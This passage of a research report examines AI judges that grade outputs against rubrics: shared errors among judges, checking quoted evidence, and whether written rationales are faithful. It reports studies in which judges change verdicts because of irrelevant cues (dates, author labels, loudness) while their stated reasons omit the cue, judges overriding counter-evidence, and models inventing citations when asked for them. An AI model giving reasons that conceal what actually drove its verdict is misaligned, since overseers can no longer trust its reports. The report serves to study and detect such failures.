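| Wrong verdicts among those | 10 (1.2%) | 80 (8.3%) |

Agreement between the judges is good evidence when their errors are independent, because the error rate falls from 10% for a single judge to 1.2% among the verdicts they agree on. When the errors are heavily shared, the rate falls only to 8.3%. The judges then agree on 96% of verdicts, so a reviewer who reads only the disagreements has less to read but misses most of the errors.

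*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested how often decision models and language models make the same errors, using 5,003 combinations of an output and a criterion. A decision model is a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. Rao and Callison-Burch expected such a model to err on different items than a language model that reasons before it answers. They checked the three language models' verdicts on the 84 graded-scale items where Jev, a decision model from the company TypeSafe, was most confident in a wrong answer. Of those 252 verdicts, 96.0% matched Jev's wrong answer. The expected share was 50.3%, based on how often each language model gave that wrong answer to other outputs with the same criterion and correct label. For the Decider, a similar model from Perplexity, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from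 the same three vendors also repeated most of these errors.

As a result, combining judges improved accuracy little. Passing Jev's less confident verdicts to one of the three language models improved on the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even when the researchers used the correct labels to choose the confidence threshold. A panel's median verdict was never reliably more accurate than the verdict of its most accurate member.

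RuVerBench, by contrast, found that three leading judges (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) shared few mistakes. The overlap between pairs of judges averaged 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding transcripts. Chance alone would produce an overlap of less than about 10% on the research reports, so the errors are still related, but a second judge would catch most of them.

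The kind of item probably explains much of the difference. RuVerBench uses yes-or-no criteria that people screened for clarity. The 84 Jev errors come from graded scales. For 72 of them, several people had rated the item, and they disagreed on 62. On the yes-or-no criteria for medical replies, the language models repeated 44.4% of the Decider's confident errors, against an expected 24.8%, which is a much weaker link. A second judge from another vendor therefore seems useful for clear factual criteria, but much less useful for vague ones such as "engaging", where an independent check would be most welcome.

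### A correct total from wrong verdicts

Suppose the parent of the feverish baby gets a longer reply, and the rubric now has ten criteria worth 1 point each.

| Criteria | Judge's verdicts | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Six criteria that the reply satisfies | met | met |
| Two criteria that it does not satisfy | not met | not met |
| Says when to call an ambulance | met | not met |
| Uses plain language | not met | met |
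| Total score | 7/10 | 7/10 |

The total is right, although two of the ten verdicts are wrong. A developer who trusted the itemised report would simplify wording that was already plain and leave out the ambulance advice the parent needed.

If a report with $n$ equally weighted criteria contains $a$ false "met" and $b$ false "not met" verdicts, the total is off by $(a-b)/n$, while the share of wrong verdicts is $(a+b)/n$. The total can therefore be accurate even when many verdicts are wrong, as long as the two types of error balance. With unequal weights, two opposite errors change the total by the difference between their criteria's weights. Comparing total scores with human totals cannot validate individual verdicts, so a developer who wants to rely on those verdicts has to test them directly. Someone who only needs the total can tolerate a judge with many balanced errors.

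### Whether itemising makes grades more accurate

Splitting a judgement into parts might make it more accurate as well as easier to check. *AI in University Assessment*, a large British study by the research project OpRaise, came close to testing this. The study, which the University of Cambridge (2026) announced in May, compares AI marks with the official marks of 761 psychology essays from three universities. The researchers tried 27 combinations of instructions on each of three models. In some, the model gave an overall mark directly. In others, it scored each dimension of the rubric before giving an overall mark, or chose a degree class and then a mark within it.

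The report gives results only for each model's best combination and does not identify the scoring method used, so readers cannot tell whether itemising helped. With the best instructions, the combined mark of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash fell in the same degree class as the human mark for 63% of essays at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan. It differed from the human mark by an average of 5.2 marks out of 100 at Cambridge and Nottingham, and 8.3 at Manchester Metropolitan.

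The three models pulled marks towards the middle, overrating weak essays and underrating strong ones. They also gave higher marks to longer essays and to essays with a wider vocabulary, though length and vocabulary hardly affected the human marks. All three had these tendencies to some extent, and their marks were closer to one another's than to the human markers'. Averaging the models' marks did not remove the pull towards the middle, as expected when models share an error.

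A smaller study found the same pattern even with explicit criteria. In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, researchers gave two versions of ChatGPT 50 bioscience essays and seven assessment criteria. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* reports that weak essays received inflated marks and strong ones lower marks, and that the AI and human marks for one essay differed by 40.

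Itemising may help more with some kinds of work than with others. In *Criterion-referenceability determines LLM-as-a-judge validity across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human marks on structured exam questions, essays and scientific plots, and concluded that the validity of AI marking depends on how far explicit criteria can settle the mark. Listing seven criteria for an essay does not give it the kind of steps that a marker can tick off in a physics calculation.

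This result and the earlier ones show no general accuracy advantage for itemised grading. In the earlier results, training on a single rating from a whole rubric produced the stronger medical model, and attorneys ranked answers better by comparing them. The Thai bar exam study does not test for such an advantage, because every grader chose one of eight tiers and then a score within it, and nobody graded the same answers criterion by criterion. It is more useful for deciding what to count as an error when experts disagree.

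### When there is no agreed right verdict

Measuring an error rate requires correct answers to compare the verdicts with. In ELLIPSE, a collection of English learners' essays used by Rao and Callison-Burch, individual raters matched the rounded average of the other raters only 51.4% of the time. Nearly half of the final labels came from averages exactly halfway between two levels, so the rounding rule decided them. With the same verdicts, the Decider marks almost half a level too low on average if halves round up, but has no average error if they round down.

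Disagreement can be confined to a few items. In the Thai study, the three examiners agreed with each other about as well as the three leading AI judges did on 12 of the 15 answers (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the judges). The other three answers were the ones that omitted the decisive exception. The regulation allows 0 to 1 points for a correct answer with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 for one with good reasoning, so the two readings of the omission lead to very different scores.

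On one of these answers, the examiners gave 1, 7 and 8 points, and the three AI judges gave 5.5, 6 and 5.5. Every judge mentioned the missing section in its justification, so none overlooked it. The score of 6 is five points above one examiner's score and one or two points below the others', so whether it is wrong depends on which examiner is used as the reference.

Of the 26 AI judges, 22 scored these three answers in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and three fell in between. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to the strict examiner, scoring two of the answers 1 and 0.5, but it gave the third 5.5. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that the usual way of choosing a judge reinforces this leniency. Two of the three examiners were lenient, so the panel's average is closer to their scores. A developer who picks the judge that agrees best with that average will tend to reject one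 that grades like the strict examiner, and doing so will raise the measured accuracy.

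## Checking that quoted evidence exists and supports the verdict

An evidence quote lets a reviewer start from one passage instead of the whole output. Before the quote can justify a verdict, four questions need an answer:

1. Existence: do the quoted words occur in the graded output?
2. Source: did the judge take them from the output, and not from the question, the rubric or a reference answer that it also read?
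3. Support: do they justify the verdict under the wording of the criterion?
4. Contradiction: does anything elsewhere in the output overturn them?

A program can check whether a quotation exists, and largely whether it comes from the stated source, by comparing strings. Support and contradiction depend on what the words mean. Nagl makes a similar distinction, using the example of an exam candidate who states a legal rule only to reject it. A string check will find the rule in the exam script even though the candidate has not endorsed it.

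In the report on the feverish baby, "Please call your doctor today" passes on all four counts for the criterion about same-day care. Suppose the reply also included "If she is feeding well, the call can wait until Monday." The quote would still exist, come from the reply, and support the verdict when read alone, but the reply would no longer clearly urge same-day care.

### Matching a quote to the text

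Models often copy a passage with small changes, such as straight quotation marks for curly ones or a missing line break. An exact search then fails even though the quote is accurate. A practical matcher therefore works in stages:

1. Search the output for the quote, character for character.
2. If that fails, normalise both texts. Convert them to lower case, replace curly quotation marks and long dashes with plain ones, and reduce every run of spaces and line breaks to a single space. Then search again.
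3. If that also fails, find the stretch of the output that most resembles the quote.
4. Return the location of the match, the original words at that location, and the stage that produced it.

The usual measure of resemblance is edit distance, the number of single characters that one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. Let $D(i,j)$ be the smallest number of edits between the first $i$ characters of the quote $q$ and some stretch of the output $t$ that ends at character $j$. Then

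$$D(i,j) = \min\{D(i-1,j)+1,\; D(i,j-1)+1,\; D(i-1,j-1)+[q_i \neq t_j]\}$$

where the bracket is 1 if the two characters differ and 0 if they match. Setting $D(0,j)=0$ lets the match begin anywhere in the output, and $D(i,0)=i$. Once $i$ reaches the end of the quote, the smallest value of $D$ shows where the closest stretch ends. For a 100-character quote and a 100,000-character report this takes about ten million small steps, which is trivial for a computer.

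Two passages with a small edit distance can differ greatly in meaning. If the fever reply says "you can give 2.5 ml of infant paracetamol" and the judge quotes it as "you can give 25 ml of infant paracetamol", only one character is missing, but the dose is ten times too high. The program should therefore use an approximate match only to find the passage, then show the reviewer the original words and mark the quote as altered. Too much normalisation carries the same risk, because a program that strips out all punctuation turns 2.5 into 25 and then reports a perfect match.

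In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a matcher of this kind to test how well 14 language models support clinical answers with verbatim quotes from medical guidelines. The matcher accepts exact matches, normalised matches, and quotes with an ellipsis whose fragments occur in the original order, but it has no edit-distance stage. The choice of rules greatly affects the results for some models. Only 44.8% of the quotes from Claude Haiku 4.5 matched exactly, and the looser rules raised the figure to 69.0%. For Claude Opus 5, 99.5% matched exactly and the rest matched after normalisation.

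The ellipsis rule lets spliced quotes through. For example, "a temperature of 38 °C or more ... you can give 2.5 ml of infant paracetamol" joins two real fragments of the fever reply in the right order but leaves out the same-day check, so paracetamol looks like the reply's main advice for a fever. RULERS, the grading system of Hong and colleagues, has a stricter rule for sentence-level evidence. Software splits the output into numbered sentences, and the judge must give a sentence number and a quote that occurs word for word in that sentence. This prevents splices across sentences, but a judge could still cut "do not give aspirin" down to "give aspirin".

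Even an accurate paraphrase usually fails at every stage. The program cannot distinguish a fair paraphrase from invented text, so it can only report that it found no match.

### Where the words came from

A program that checks whether a judge's quotes exist should search only the graded output. The judge's prompt usually also contains the question and the criterion, and sometimes a reference answer. Suppose the reference answer contains "38 °C or more", but the chatbot wrote only "a high temperature". The judge might copy the figure from the reference answer and credit the chatbot with it. A search of the whole prompt would find the quote and pass it.

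Even a quote that appears in the output may only repeat what its author was given. A student can copy sentences from the exam question, and a chatbot can repeat the user's description of a symptom. Nagl recommends giving the judge a bare copy of the exam facts before it grades real scripts, and checking that the copy scores near zero. A program can also flag quotes that appear in the question.

Lawyers face a related problem when they check citations. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) describes a court filing that gives the correct reference for a real case, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, but attributes to it a quotation that is not in the opinion. Looking up the case would not reveal the error, but searching the opinion for the quotation would.

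Code is a better tool for these lookups than another language model. In *GhostCite* (2026), 13 models with online search each classified 100 bibliographic references, half of them invalid. Their average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Only one model did better than guessing, with 56%, and it rejected 88% of the valid references along with all 50 invalid ones. Finding a quote in a text already in the prompt is easier, but a string search does it almost perfectly and takes very little compute.

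### When the check fails

A failed match is evidence about the judge, not about the graded work, which is why Nagl's rule treats an invalid quote as a system error and never as grounds for a deduction. For example, the fever reply's total is 5/9 with correct verdicts. If a program changed every verdict with an unmatched quote to "does not apply", the same reply could get a very different total. If the judge misquoted "Please call your doctor today", the reply would lose 5 points and its total would fall to 0. If the judge misquoted the dose, the 3-point penalty would disappear and the total would rise to 8/9.

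Nagl therefore wants grading systems to distinguish four states: not met, not applicable, uncertain, and check failed. The "check failed" label also lets a developer count how often the judge misquotes.

The checking tool can fail too. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, used an AI judge with web search to decide whether the works other models cited were real. During data collection, the searches became less reliable, and the judge began classifying real works as fabricated because it could not find them. Naboulsi treats the fabrication rates from that period as upper bounds.

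### Whether the passage supports the verdict

The best measurements of how well cited evidence supports a claim come from studies of AI-written answers, in which the model cites sources for its own claims. These studies show how far a genuine quote or citation can fall short of what it is supposed to prove, but their error rates may not carry over to judges, which cite the output they are evaluating to support a verdict.

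In the clinical study, each model received 222 questions with relevant sections from four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. It had to answer in two or three sentences and attach a short verbatim quote to every claim. A program checked the quotes, and a second model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, decided whether each quote supported every point of its claim. The researchers then repeated the test, instructing the models to choose quotes that support every point.

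| Model | Claims with a verbatim quote | Claims fully supported by their quotes | Fully supported under the stricter instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 88.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 82.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 54.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 45.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 30.9% |

An existence check would hardly distinguish the first five models. Their quotes were almost never irrelevant, but they often left out a detail. Of the 645 claims by Claude Opus 5 that had a verbatim quote, the quotes fully supported 244, partly supported 399 and gave no support to 2. One claim advised low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. The quote covered the dose and the purpose but not the starting date. (The 37.1% is somewhat low for this model, since two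 further runs gave 43.4% and 43.2%.)

Quotes fully supported 59.3% of Claude Opus 5's claims that had fewer than 25 words, compared with 28.1% of those with 35 words or more. This is a modest argument for atomic criteria, since a quote has to support only one condition for "gives the fever threshold", rather than all three in a criterion with three conditions.

Legal citations show even more clearly that a source can exist without supporting the claim. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on legal questions without internet access. An AI judge classified the 5,140 numbered laws and rulings that the models cited on a subset of 350 questions. It found that 53.2% were correct, 45.2% were real but did not support the claim, and 1.6% did not exist. Checking only whether the citations existed would have caught about 82 of the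 roughly 2,400 errors, or 3.4%.

A judge that quotes a text in its own prompt relies much less on memory, so it should produce fewer quotes that don't appear in the text. But as judges get better at copying, a larger share of their remaining errors will probably be real quotes that don't support the verdict.

### A second model as the support checker

Both studies used a language model to assess support because reading thousands of quotes by hand would have taken too long. Both also compared the model with people.

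Two of the clinical researchers labelled 70 pairs of claims and quotes without seeing the model's labels. They agreed with DeepSeek V4 Flash about as well as with each other (kappa of 0.86 and 0.81 with the model, 0.85 between themselves). Whenever they disagreed with the model, they rated the support as stronger than it had. Both accepted all 30 pairs that the model had called fully supported. Of the 30 it had called partly supported, one person judged 4 to be fully supported and the other 5. If that rate held for Claude Opus 5, its share of fully supported claims would rise from 37% to about 46%. In this sample, DeepSeek V4 Flash's approvals were more trustworthy than its objections, so reviewing only the objections would have caught every disagreement with the model.

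In the Colombian study, the judge's flags were more reliable than its approvals. A legal team checked individual citations in a sample of answers and agreed with the judge in 91% of cases on whether an answer contained a wrong or invented citation. In every disagreement, the judge had missed a bad citation, so the true share of bad citations may be higher than 46.8%. A reviewer who read only the flagged answers would not see these errors.

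The support rate also depends on which model checks the quotes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had two other models assess the same quotes. Among Gemini 3.8 Flash's claims that had a verbatim quote, DeepSeek V4 Flash found full support for 73.5%, GPT-5 mini for 67.6% and Grok 4.3 for 53.6%. A developer who reports a support rate should therefore name the model that produced it and compare a sample of its judgments with human labels.

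In the clinical study, the checker received only the question, the claim and its quotes. This keeps the task short and prevents the checker from filling gaps with other passages, but the checker can't notice a contradiction in text it wasn't shown.

### Contradictory evidence elsewhere

A judge that looks for a supporting passage may stop once it has found one. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview missed the older evidence in the research report on 2019–2023. If it had quoted the stated period, the quote would have passed a check that it exists and a narrow check that it supports the verdict.

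Asking the judge to list evidence on both sides helps a reviewer, but it does not ensure a sound verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examines claims where the evidence was mixed and judges chose a side, although their instructions allowed them to choose neither. When they had to list the supporting and refuting evidence before deciding, most judges usually listed the counter-evidence and then ruled against it. Two open-weight judges listed it less often, in 27 of 58 cases and 13 of 37. When the list contains the counter-evidence, a reviewer can see the conflict without searching for it.

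Extra information in the prompt can also stop a judge from using evidence it has. Shah and colleagues tested this with the superseded internet standards. They compared the judges' performance on the 24 outdated citations whose replacement was missing from the record, first with the documents alone, then with the incomplete record added, and then with a warning that the record might omit replacements. They also counted false alarms on 48 answers that cited a standard that a newer document had updated but not replaced, and which was therefore still in force.

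| Judge | Caught, documents only (of 24) | Caught, incomplete record | Caught, record and warning | False alarms, documents only (of 48) | False alarms, incomplete record | False alarms, record and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

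With the incomplete record, the four judges together missed 77 outdated citations. In 75 of those cases they returned no finding at all, so a reviewer would have seen a clean report. The judges missed outdated citations even when the record contained no false statement. When its entry correctly read "no replacement recorded", Gemini caught 6, GPT-5.5 caught 10, Claude caught 11 and Gemma caught none.

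The warning restored most of the lost catches for three judges, but it also brought back their false alarms. The improvement for Claude was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Shah and colleagues infer that the three judges switched from relying on the record to relying on the documents, rather than weighing the two. In a later exploratory run, the researchers let the judges report a conflict between the record and the documents. Gemini reported one in 14 of the 24 cases, and the others did so in at most 3. The original answer format had therefore hidden a conflict that at least Gemini could report.

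A grading prompt can contain similar records, such as a reference answer, a list of known errors or a note that software has verified the quotes. A checker that reads "quote verified" might search less carefully for a contradiction, though this experiment did not test such labels. As a precaution, a developer could limit the note to what the software confirmed ("these words occur in sentence 12") and remove it in some test runs to see whether the verdicts change.

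### Verdicts of absence

A single passage can prove that an output contains something, but proving that it doesn't requires searching the whole text. So for most criteria, a quote can prove a verdict of "met" but cannot prove "not met". The reverse is true when a criterion requires that something be absent. If it reads "the response avoids misinformation", as in the convention of Gunjal and colleagues, one false sentence proves "not met", but "met" requires a full search.

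Some criteria need both kinds of proof. The last criterion for the fever reply is "Gives a dose without asking the baby's weight". The correct verdict is that it applies, and "2.5 ml of infant paracetamol" proves that the reply gives a dose. But no quote can prove that the reply never asks about weight, so the reviewer has to read all three sentences to confirm that.

Nagl accepts that an omission has no passage to quote, and asks for a reason instead. For the dose it overlooked, the judge gave the reason "No dosing advice in the reply", which was false. A search for numbers followed by "ml" or "mg" would have caught the mistake, but a keyword search based on the rubric would not have, because the reply doesn't contain the word "dose".

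A more useful entry for a verdict of absence would list the passages that come closest to satisfying the criterion and explain why each falls short. For the missed dose, the judge would have to list every sentence that mentions a medicine. If it listed the third sentence, the reader would see "2.5 ml" beside the claim that there was no dosing advice. If it left that sentence out, a search for "paracetamol" would show that the list was incomplete.

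A second model can also look for a passage that refutes the verdict. The clinical study tested a similar search on 345 partly supported claims by Claude Opus 5 that added details missing from their quotes. DeepSeek V4 Flash searched the guideline sections for the missing support and found passages for 316 of the claims, and a program confirmed that the passages were real. Counting these claims as supported raises Opus 5's share of supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1%. That figure is generous, because the program did not check whether the passages supplied the missing details. Still, the result suggests that a targeted search can find a lot that a model's first quotes left out.

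If such a search returns a passage, a reviewer can quickly decide whether it refutes the verdict of absence. An empty result is weaker evidence because the second model may have missed the same sentence as the judge.

Checking every sentence separately makes a miss less likely but produces more false leads. If a thirty-page report has 300 sentences and the checker wrongly flags 1% of the irrelevant ones, independently of one another, it will produce about three false leads per report on average, and at least one in 95% of such reports. Flagged passages should therefore go to a reviewer rather than automatically reverse the verdict.

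Even a complete search cannot resolve a dispute about what counts as present in an answer. Akarajaradwong and colleagues report that in their Thai bar exam study, the strict examiner marked an answer down for omitting the decisive section of the law, while a lenient examiner described that section as implicit but not named. A text search can confirm that the section's number, 1023/1, is missing, but not whether the candidate's reasoning relied on the section anyway or whether that would be enough.

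Requiring a quote for every verdict could lead a judge to supply an irrelevant or invented one when no suitable passage exists. Naboulsi tested open-weight models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Asking for citations sharply increased the rate of invented ones in the post-trained models, in law, medicine and computing-related science. Those models were answering from memory, so the comparison with judges is loose, but the verdict form should still let a judge record a verdict of absence without a quote.

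### RULERS

RULERS, which Hong and colleagues introduced in January 2026, combines a fixed rubric, quote checks and a statistical adjustment of scores to match human grades more closely. A language model first turns the human-written rubric into a checklist, with a description of each score level and a rule for the evidence each item needs. Software locks this version and computes its hash, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the text. The judge uses this version for every output in the task, and a reviewer can confirm this with the hash.

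Locking keeps the rubric consistent, but the locked version may still be wrong. Hong and colleagues ran the conversion three times on each of four rubrics. Every run produced 20 items, and almost all of them had a basis in the original rubric. But the evidence rules varied considerably. For a benchmark of short texts written from data, an average of 10.7 items required a sentence-level quote, with a standard deviation of 8.1. Two developers starting from the same rubric could therefore lock versions that require quite different evidence.

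The verifier checks paragraph-level passages against the cited paragraph, as it checks quotes against the cited sentence. For a judgement about the whole text, it checks the representative passages but not the judge's diagnosis of them. None of the evidence rules is designed for verdicts that something is absent.

One of Hong and colleagues' goals for their system is that a minimum share of evidence items pass their rule, but they do not report this share for any of their four benchmarks. They do report it for one worked example, a student essay in which all eight evidence items passed. One of the eight criteria is whether the essay puts its reasons in a coherent order, and the judge's evidence is a sentence saying that there are "a few different reasons". That sentence is in the essay, but it does not show how the reasons are ordered. Another item contains no quote, only the judge's comment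 on readability. A perfect score on this measure is therefore possible even when some of the evidence is weak.

The main experiments measure agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa that penalises large differences more heavily than small ones. RULERS did better than four other grading methods in 14 of 16 combinations of benchmark and judge. All the judges were models from 2024, so the absolute scores are out of date. The comparisons between versions of the system are more informative. These are the results with GPT-4o mini:

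| Benchmark | One overall score | Overall score, adjusted to human grades | Full RULERS | RULERS without evidence checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.708 | 0.683 |
| Summaries | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.398 | 0.374 |
| English learners' essays | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.529 | 0.509 |
| Texts written from data | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.614 | 0.561 |

Adjusting the overall scores to human grades closes part of the gap, but RULERS keeps a clear lead on the two sets of essays. On summaries the lead is within the margin of error.

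Removing the evidence requirement and its checks lowered agreement on all four benchmarks, by 0.02 to 0.05. These drops were about the size of the standard errors or not much larger, and on every benchmark they were smaller than the drops from removing the locked rubric or the final step of the adjustment. Requiring quotes may make the scores slightly more accurate, but the stronger reason to require them is that people can check the quotes.

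The comparison with adjusted overall scores also favours RULERS because its statistical model receives more information. In the worked example, that model produces the final score from the four trait scores, the essay's length, and figures for confidence and uncertainty, while the model used for adjustment receives only the overall scores. Human graders often give longer essays higher marks, so some of RULERS's advantage on essays may come from length rather than from the checklist or the quotes. Confirming every quote in the report would not tell a reviewer how much the essay's length contributed to its grade.

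## Whether the written reasons determine the verdict and the score

A judge can favour an essay because it is long, then support its verdict with a quote that passes the checks for existence, source and support but played no part in the decision. This can happen because most texts contain material that could support more than one verdict. In the report on the feverish baby, the judge found that the reply uses plain language and quoted "needs a same-day check". If it had decided the opposite, it could have quoted "infant paracetamol" as jargon.

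A rationale is faithful if it states what produced the verdict. Language models generate text one token at a time, and anything in the prompt can influence each token, so a rationale can leave out something that changed the verdict. A judge can also collect evidence fairly and still give a verdict that doesn't depend on it, or a score that doesn't depend on its verdicts.

### Changing an irrelevant cue

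Nobody can tell whether a rationale is faithful by reading it, but an experiment can show that it isn't. The experimenter keeps the graded text fixed, changes something that should not matter, such as a label naming the author, and runs the judge again. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, call a judge cue-invariant if the change makes no difference:

$$\Pr(r \mid X, C) = \Pr(r \mid X), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\phi(e) \mid X, C] = \mathbb{E}[\phi(e) \mid X]$$

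Here $X$ is the text, $C$ the irrelevant cue, $r$ the verdict and $e$ the explanation. The function $\phi$ is any measurable property of the explanation, such as how often it praises detail. If the verdict changes with the cue and the explanation never mentions the cue, the explanation is unfaithful. If neither the verdict nor the explanation changes, the judge has passed for that cue, but another cue may still affect it.

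Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) ran this test with false dates in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. Judges compared two answers, one labelled as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, and then saw the same pair with the labels swapped. On 100 pairs of factual explanations, the swap changed how often Qwen3-235B chose the first answer by 32 percentage points, and 57% of its reasons mentioned the date. On 100 pairs of creative texts, the change was 29 points, and 5% of its reasons mentioned the date. For Gemma 3 27B, the change was 37 points on the factual pairs, where 46% of its reasons mentioned the date, and 31 points on the creative pairs, where none did.

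A date is arguably relevant to a factual explanation, since an answer from 1950 could be out of date. A date is much harder to defend as a reason to prefer a story, and the judges' written reasons almost never mentioned it when they compared stories. The factual pairs also show that mentioning a cue does not remove its influence. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), two older judges, GPT-4o and a Gemini model, changed their verdicts in response to similar labels, but their justifications never mentioned the labels.

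The cue can also be part of the work itself. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges of recorded speech, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the researchers made a recording 6 decibels louder and changed nothing else, all five judges that compared recordings in pairs favoured the louder version, choosing it 54% to 62% of the time. The judges also preferred richer wording with the same meaning 71% of the time, compared with 55% for human listeners. In their rationales, the judges rarely mentioned the feature that had changed and used the same few broad terms for very different recordings.

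Huo and colleagues distinguish between whether a verdict follows logically from the stated reasons and whether those reasons include what changed the verdict. If a judge prefers a clip because it is louder but praises its clarity, the verdict follows from the stated reason, but the judge has left out the loudness that changed it.

### Fixing the evidence before the verdict

One possible remedy is to make the judge commit to its evidence before giving a verdict. Tapwal and colleagues tested this with five small open-weight judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They built a set of 1,000 summaries, some written by language models and others assembled by older software that extracts sentences. Each judge compared two summaries of the same document and could call a tie.

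For most tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so a label could not reflect a real difference in quality. Two people who compared the summaries for 100 documents called 94 and 92 of the pairs ties. The judges saw the pairs under five conditions:

- no labels;
- labels attributing one summary to a language model and the other to traditional software;
- the same labels, swapped;
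- placebo labels, which looked credible but carried no information;
- swapped labels, followed by a correction.

Each judge also worked under three protocols. Under the direct protocol, it gave a verdict and a brief explanation. Under the criterion-guided protocol, it was prompted to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before giving its verdict. Under the evidence-first protocol, it wrote notes on each criterion with quoted passages, and could not edit them afterwards. It then scored the summaries from 0 to 5 on each criterion using only those notes, and the scores determined the verdict.

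The table shows how often each judge changed its verdict after the correction.

| Judge | Direct | Criterion-guided | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 85% | 80% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 80% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | 76% | 76% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 82% | 18% |
| Zephyr-7B | 82% | 80% | 15% |

The labels may not explain all of this large gap. Under the direct protocol, Mistral-7B chose the same candidate in all 1,000 pairs, whether it saw the original or the swapped labels from the start. But it changed 76% of its verdicts when a correction arrived midway, and may have treated the correction as a hint that its answer was wrong. The evidence-first protocol also makes revision harder by design, because the judge cannot add new evidence.

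Ties also complicate the result, because a judge that called every pair a tie would never change its verdict. The evidence-first judges called 82% to 94% of the unlabelled pairs ties. A tie was usually the right answer for these pairs, but the result gives little indication of how stable the protocol is when one summary is better.

Ties can't fully explain the difference, though, because the criterion-guided judges also called 71% to 84% of the unlabelled pairs ties. When the original labels were shown, these judges called only 8% to 22% of pairs ties, and most of their new preferences went to the summary labelled as a language model's. The evidence-first judges called ties at almost the same rate with the labels as without them. This comparison is the study's best evidence that fixing the evidence reduces the influence of labels.

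When Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text, the share of verdicts favouring it rose by 9 to 14 percentage points under the criterion-guided protocol, 4 to 11 under the direct protocol, and at most 2 under the evidence-first protocol. Between 48% and 70% of the criterion-guided explanations used language that matched the padding, compared with 30% to 55% of the direct ones. Rewriting a summary in a more confident tone had a similar effect. Criteria may make this problem worse because a judge can use them to justify an irrelevant preference. For example, a judge that favours longer texts can describe them as more complete.

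This does not mean that itemised reports are more vulnerable than holistic scores. The criterion-guided prompt asked for one overall verdict and a few sentences of explanation, not a verdict on each criterion. The evidence-first protocol, which includes notes and scores for each criterion, is closer to an itemised report, and it did best. But the study covers only summaries and small models, and reports no confidence intervals or repeated runs.

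The judges also saw the labels while writing their notes. A biased judge could therefore quote the best passages of one summary and the worst of the other, then score both strictly from those notes. Holding the evidence fixed would preserve that bias. If the labels serve no purpose, leaving them out of the prompt is simpler.

### When the critique matches the verdict

Zhang and colleagues found a better match when the judge gave its verdict before its critique, which seems to favour the opposite design. With that order, their two judges, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, also agreed best with a majority vote of three stronger models in five of eight settings. Models trained with verdict-first judges had the highest average score in 12 of 16 comparisons.

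Consistency between a critique and its verdict does not show that the critique is faithful. Suppose a program replaced the judge's verdict with a coin toss and then prompted the judge to explain the result. A fluent model could write a matching critique every time, and an auditor that checked only for a match would give it a perfect score, even though the coin toss determined every verdict. The problem is similar when a judge gives its verdict first, because the verdict is already set when it writes the critique.

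A mismatch between the written reason and the verdict is more informative than a match. When GPT-5.4 Mini described a bar exam candidate's reasoning as wrong but chose the tier for good reasoning, either the description or the tier had to be wrong. Checking for consistency is therefore a useful way to find bad entries, but a match doesn't prove that an entry is good.

A critique written before the verdict can affect it, and *Cherry-pick Override* gives unusually direct evidence that it does. The study tested judges on factual claims, using an answer format that put the reasoning before the verdict. In all 279 responses from one open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, the model gave its chosen verdict a probability of at least 0.99998 when it reached the point of writing it. The reasoning had already settled the verdict by then. The result doesn't show what produced the reasoning, which a label or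 a long text could have shaped from the first sentence.

Writing the critique first can also make the verdict worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write an inaccurate critique and then base its verdict on it, which would explain why their smaller judge gained most from giving the verdict first. The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Tapwal and colleagues measured whether irrelevant cues change the verdict, while Zhang and colleagues measured whether the critique fits the verdict and whether the verdict is right. A developer who wants reasons that can shape the verdict has to ask for them first, and should then test whether this order makes the verdicts less accurate.

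### Evidence that the judge overrides

A judge can rule against the evidence even when the evidence comes first. *Cherry-pick Override* includes 150 claims that the dataset labels as having both supporting and refuting evidence. One is that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence generally refutes this for healthy people but includes a qualification about long use of N-95 masks by patients with lung disease. A panel of three judges could have answered "conflicting" but answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96.

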